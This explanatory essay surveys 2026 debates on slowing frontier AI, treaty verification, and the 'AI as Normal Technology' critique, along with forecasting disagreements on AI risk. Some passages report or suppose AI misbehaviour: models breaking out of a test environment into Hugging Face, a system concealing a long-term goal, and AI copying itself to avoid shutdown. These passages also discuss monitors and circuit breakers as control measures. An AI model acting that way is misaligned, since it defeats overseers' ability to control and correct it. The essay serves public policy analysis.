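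The main case for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI development, is that more time would help with most of these dangers, though it wouldn't solve any of them. In a July statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company staff asked for the tools to make this possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in an essay on 12 September, writing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used it to work on alignment. TechRadar's piece of the same title reports that Elon Musk called him "right" and that Sam Altman also wanted a slower pace.

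At the same time, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted these measures.

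The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The estimate shows how little a single company can delay those capabilities by stopping one part of its work. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and nothing obliged its competitors to stop.

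The six-week delay had purposes besides postponing AGI. Six weeks may be enough to fix a security problem, and giving up that time is also a way for Anthropic to show that it means what it says. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about credible commitments, its rivals should respond by slowing down a little. But one company's six-week delay is a very small test of that theory, and a rival could just as easily use the time to catch up.

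The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look*, it proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, thinks AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' work without being able to copy the model.

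Kokotajlo knows that politicians may not listen. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he told Axios.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected slowing down because he thought China would catch up. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," that the United States was ahead, and that he wanted to keep it that way.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts this objection into a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number, ψ (psi), that measures how intense the rivalry is:

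security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Suppose ψ is 1, so only the size of the lead matters. If the United States gives up 10 points of capability by slowing down and China gives up none, American security falls by 10. But if both give up 10, the lead stays the same and neither country is less secure. Trump's objection is therefore a good one against slowing down alone, but it is much weaker against a slowdown that both countries join, provided each can tell whether the other is cheating.

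The Chinese government also objected, describing the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Beijing could easily see a call to slow down, paired with insistence that China must not lead, as a plan to keep America ahead. That objection is about who would benefit from a slowdown and doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous.

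In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk yet from such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

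The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. But it isn't a negotiating position, and a government can warn of that risk while building AI as fast as it can, as AI companies do. An offer from China to let inspectors into its data centres would be stronger evidence.

### What an agreement would have to verify

One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to limit. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agreement on AI could limit chips, the computation used in a training run, the abilities of the finished model, or the use of AI to do AI research. Chips are roughly the easiest of these to check, and each one after that is harder.

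Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor because few factories can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide. MIRI would therefore draw the red line at chip production or at the amount of computing power in one place, well before anyone has built a dangerous model. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest ways to track where chips are and to inspect data centres with help from AI.

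However, a fixed limit on computation would get weaker every year. Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If algorithms keep improving about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed about 36 times as much computation when the ban began. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms too. A new algorithm can fit on a laptop, so inspectors would need access to researchers and their records as well as buildings.

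They would also need time to act. Suppose a country that breaks the agreement needs six months to gain a dangerous lead. If inspectors visit every three months and take another month to confirm their findings, the other side has at least two months to respond. If the country needs only six weeks, it could gain that lead before the next visit. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections of an intelligence explosion have it taking months to years, while MIRI warns that it might be too quick to detect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such a "breakout" would be so easy and tempting that no arms control agreement on AI could be stable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

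Inspections might even make things worse unless both sides also enforced limits on development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two bitter rivals who learn how close they are take more risks, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Information is safer when each side has agreed to stop at a certain point and can use the information to check that the other has stopped.

Preparing for an attack could also make inspections harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure so that a first strike can't destroy it. But this would hide data centres from inspectors as well, so the two governments would have to decide before building them whether protection or inspection mattered more.

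## The case against treating AGI as a special danger

A treaty with inspectors in data centres makes sense only if AGI would be dangerous in a way that earlier technologies were not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it would not be. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most developed version of this view.

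Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but don't mean that it is trivial. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and they expect its capabilities to keep growing. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will escape its makers' control.

Among other sceptics, one may deny that AGI is near, another that it is dangerous, and a third only that the danger calls for special policy.

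### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI methods can advance very fast without speeding up the social changes that follow. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use the products, and finally organisations, habits and laws change to suit them. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming: the language model, then the AI code editor, then people making simple apps for themselves, then software tailored to each user.

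AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving and more driving yields better data. But this process has taken over two decades because mistakes on the road are so dangerous.

Hospitals have also learned to be careful with predictive tools. The medical software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useful only after somebody has spotted the infection.

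Safety is less of a concern in ordinary offices, but people there still take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

That figure is old, and AI agents have improved a lot since. Narayanan argued in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that software engineers, who adopted agents early, still show the same pattern. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of their work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, even if coding were instant, such a team would be only 1.5 times as fast.

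Narayanan's team also measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company could hand over those tasks without checking the results. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless for work nobody checks. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

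The argument is compatible with AGI being near. Narayanan even says that in one sense it is already here, because today's models could eventually transform the economy without getting any better. He expects that transformation to take a couple of decades. The argument is weakest inside the AI companies themselves. Their staff adopt new models at once and don't need a regulator's approval to run experiments, so if AI speeds up any work quickly, it will be AI research.

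### Capability is not power

The second part of the essay is about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor split the usual account into two steps. First, AI becomes more capable and so gains power, meaning the ability to change its environment. Then people lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they try to ensure that a powerful system will have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather let AI's capabilities grow without limit but keep it from gaining power.

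Engineers have many ways to do this. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. A hospital could let an AI manage its medicine cupboard but prevent it from ordering more than a day's supply of morphine, even if the AI surpassed every human expert in pharmacology. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set limit, much as they halt trading on stock exchanges during a crash. Auditors can examine a system before release, and simpler, more dependable programs can monitor a more capable one.

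This would fail against a machine that could talk anyone into anything, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a machine is possible. They argue that people are powerful because of their knowledge and tools rather than their biology, and that AI is one more tool, so AI alone should be compared with people who have AI. They expect AI to far outperform people in only a few fields, such as chess, where raw speed matters. They also make two testable predictions: AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

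The imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips does so because it takes its orders too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give such a system that much power. A robot that robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly would be switched off and redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory.

However, a system with a long-term goal might fetch paperclips as asked for years while concealing that goal. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help catch it. That may be right, but it makes safety depend on tools that still work imperfectly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough.

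The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. According to the essay, AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before anyone had deployed them. However, stricter versions of the controls the essay recommends might well have stopped the models.

Narayanan also argues that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not the AI is aligned. He thinks people should fight it through politics instead of accepting it and hoping alignment works. The slogan "Intelligence isn't power" became the title of his October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show.

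This part of the case does deny that AGI is especially dangerous, provided that people keep using the controls.

### Races that regulators ended

Competition might lead companies to drop the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, have cut safety to compete, and that they stopped once regulators made companies pay for the harm they caused.

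Self-driving cars are their modern example. Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies, including Tesla, are too few to establish a rule, but they show that carelessness isn't always rewarded.

Social media went differently, as the essay acknowledges. It is easy to tell whose car hit someone, but very hard to show that an app's recommendations caused a teenager's depression, and regulators were slow to act. AI will probably have some uses whose harms are easy to trace and others whose harms are hard to trace.

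Narayanan and Kapoor think rivalry between countries over AI is better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so governments never raced to build careless ones. But the comparison covers only accidents in civilian use. Their essay leaves out military AI because, they say, it needs a deeper analysis, so it doesn't address Mark Gubrud's worry about obedient machines in an arms race.

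### Resilience or restriction

Governments could try to limit who gets powerful AI by licensing developers, controlling chip exports, or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would fail. The know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so the restrictions would have to become ever harsher. They would also leave a few companies in charge of models that everyone relied on, and a single leak or flaw could then do enormous damage.

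Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their measures include fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents and releasing models openly. Most of these would help whatever AI turns out to be, but open release might not. It gives defenders better tools and prevents monopoly, yet it would be reckless if superintelligence were coming. They accept that no compromise removes this conflict.

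In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) agreed that AI would change jobs slowly but thought its unforeseen abilities in hacking and biology were abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

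Narayanan and Kapoor then argue from history that defenders can keep up. For years anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that find software flaws far faster than an unaided person, and they came to be used mainly for defense. The American government once tried to restrict encryption and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

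They don't rule out restriction, but they say the case for it has to be stronger when the harm hasn't happened yet, when the burden falls on people who didn't cause it, and when a government bypasses its normal procedures. They also estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

This is an argument about policy, and it could be right even if AI is very dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out its main weakness, which is that resilience requires many agencies, companies and hospitals to do their jobs well, and the federal government has done little about it so far. A few months' delay is also more useful if people spend it repairing things, so the two approaches needn't compete.

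### What changed by 2026

The main change concerns recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argued that the thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, and that the field was nowhere close to that. By July 2026, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He now thought recursive self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory.

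He wasn't very worried about it, though. He expects self-improvement to help most where a computer can check the result, such as making models faster and cheaper, and to do much less for creativity. It also couldn't shorten a clinical trial that needs thousands of patients and ten years or more. He told the same audience that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. That is hard to reconcile with the new exception, since a discontinuity big enough to break the framework would presumably start in a laboratory.

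In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. Measuring AI's progress towards self-improvement comes first on its research agenda, ahead of jobs and institutions. The founders still believe that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

They have also changed their tone on hacking. In the 2025 essay, they said that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. In the reply to Thompson, they warn that AI might upset the balance again, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

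### LeCun's near-zero

Yann LeCun's doubts about language models are a reason to think AGI isn't near. He also denies that it would be dangerous, and has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is.

LeCun sees no connection between being intelligent and wanting to dominate. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people crave power because they evolved as social animals competing for status, a history that machines don't share.

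He also thinks engineers can build safety into AI. The system he proposed in 2022 picks the plan with the lowest "cost", and part of that cost is fixed so that training can't alter it. Engineers could use the fixed part to rule out, say, swinging a robot's arm when a person is within reach. He expects human-level AI to develop through many weaker systems, which engineers will test and correct, much as they made jet engines reliable over decades.

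The first of these reasons misses Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on any craving for power. The second is better, because a machine that can't consider a harmful plan won't choose one. But somebody would have to define harm in terms the machine can measure, and that is a large part of the alignment problem. The leading companies also aren't building LeCun's design. This matters mainly if language models can become AGI, which he denies, because the companies could then build AGI without the guardrails he describes.

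### A bad goal for research

Sixteen researchers, including Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, object to AGI as an idea. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it hard for a field to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes every one of them worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
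| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides the fact that people want different things |
| Supercharging bad science | Claims are too vague for any experiment to refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Choices about what is worth having look like purely technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck picks the goal |
| Generality debt | "It can do anything" becomes an excuse to put off deciding what it is for |
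| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say |

The fifth trap creates a practical problem for testing. Engineers test a bridge or a drug under the conditions in which people will use it. A product meant for any task in any setting has no specific conditions of use, so nobody can say what passing a test would mean.

The field has fallen into the fourth trap before. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry invested heavily in another approach. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that AGI is now favored in the same way as that other approach. They would like the field to pursue many specific goals at once and to involve more people in choosing them.

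They think the word "AGI" now has too much cultural weight for even a better definition to fix, because both enthusiasts and alarmists can attach whatever they like to it when they want power or money. They do accept that the DeepMind grades avoid some of the problems.

This is persuasive as advice to researchers, but it doesn't show, and isn't meant to show, that AGI is far off or would be safe. A company pursuing a badly defined goal can still build something powerful along the way. Someone could accept the whole paper, drop the term "AGI", and worry instead about a more specific danger, such as an AI system with expert-level virology skills.

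### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics object mainly to the attention that predictions of extinction get. They say that while newspapers discuss the end of the world, companies escape questions about biased software, lost jobs and misinformation. Someone can make this argument and still believe that AGI is near or dangerous, although many who make it doubt both.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps, each of which needs evidence. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. Investment did rise as warnings spread, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both. It also isn't obvious that more hype means less scrutiny, since famous companies attract critics too.

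Part of the argument is testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed different groups of people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers. If the critics were right, the people who read about catastrophe should have cared less about bias or misinformation.

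Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. People were also much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. These findings come from three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation programme. With that many participants, the experiments are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

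Sympathy for the other side is also unlikely to explain the result, since Hoes announced it with a joke about "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to argue that fears about AI generally go together. The 2023 survey of AI authors fits this, since most of them worried about misinformation and many of the same people thought there was a real chance of extinction.

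But reading a few headlines is not like living through years of coverage, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than an office can investigate both. If a regulator has 20 inspectors and assigns 15 to check whether new models could escape, five are left to examine software that rejects job applicants unfairly, however worried the public is about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the subject, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that the experiments count against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody seems to have settled that second question, which matters more for policy.

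### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They know of two sound ways to get a probability. One is to count past events in a reference class of similar cases, as an insurer counts crashes among similar drivers. The other is to calculate it from a tested theory, as a poker player works out the odds from the rules and the deck. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class and no tested theory, and no forecaster has a track record on the question. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which is why their estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

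Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability can express. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and more observations settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid's. They call it "speculative" because the real risk may be zero, and research could show that it is.

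That label sounds too dismissive. Nobody ignored the asteroid, and governments would have had good reason to prepare if the number had kept rising.

The usual reply to the whole objection is that people have to make decisions before they have a reference class. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove a fifth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. It is worth the money if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.05%. If it costs $100 billion, the chance has to be above 0.5%. A government that rejects the programme because nobody knows the probability is acting as if the probability were low.

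Narayanan and Kapoor make the good counterargument that the programme's effect is uncertain too. It could increase the risk, perhaps by concentrating AI in a few hands. If it is as likely to raise the risk by a fifth as to lower it by a fifth, no estimate of the risk can justify it. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject. So they recommend policies that help under many different assumptions.

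This works well for cheap measures such as accident reporting. For expensive ones, somebody still has to judge which dangers justify the expense, and an unwritten judgement is harder to criticise than a numerical estimate. The essay itself relies on such judgements when it ranks misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It is also meant to describe the median outcome, so a person could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still put the chance of disaster at 5%.

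### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss its risks, to see whether they would agree if they listened to each other for long enough. The worried group were all experts on AI or on existential risk, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

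Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After two months, the worried group's figure was still about 167 times the sceptics'. This dispute affects only some decisions. On the invented costs above, both groups should pay for the $10 billion programme, but only the worried group should pay for the $100 billion one.

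The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030 and how far to trust an argument with no close precedent. Sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived so far, while the worried group gave more weight to reasoning about what a machine cleverer than people could do.

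The two groups were much closer to agreement about the very long run. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the most striking results. People who seem complacent about this century can therefore be quite pessimistic about later ones. But these outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, so the figures don't show that the sceptics expect extinction eventually.

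Eleven people can't represent sceptics in general, and both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. Two months of reading and discussion had shifted the worried group's answers by five percentage points and the sceptics' by 0.02.
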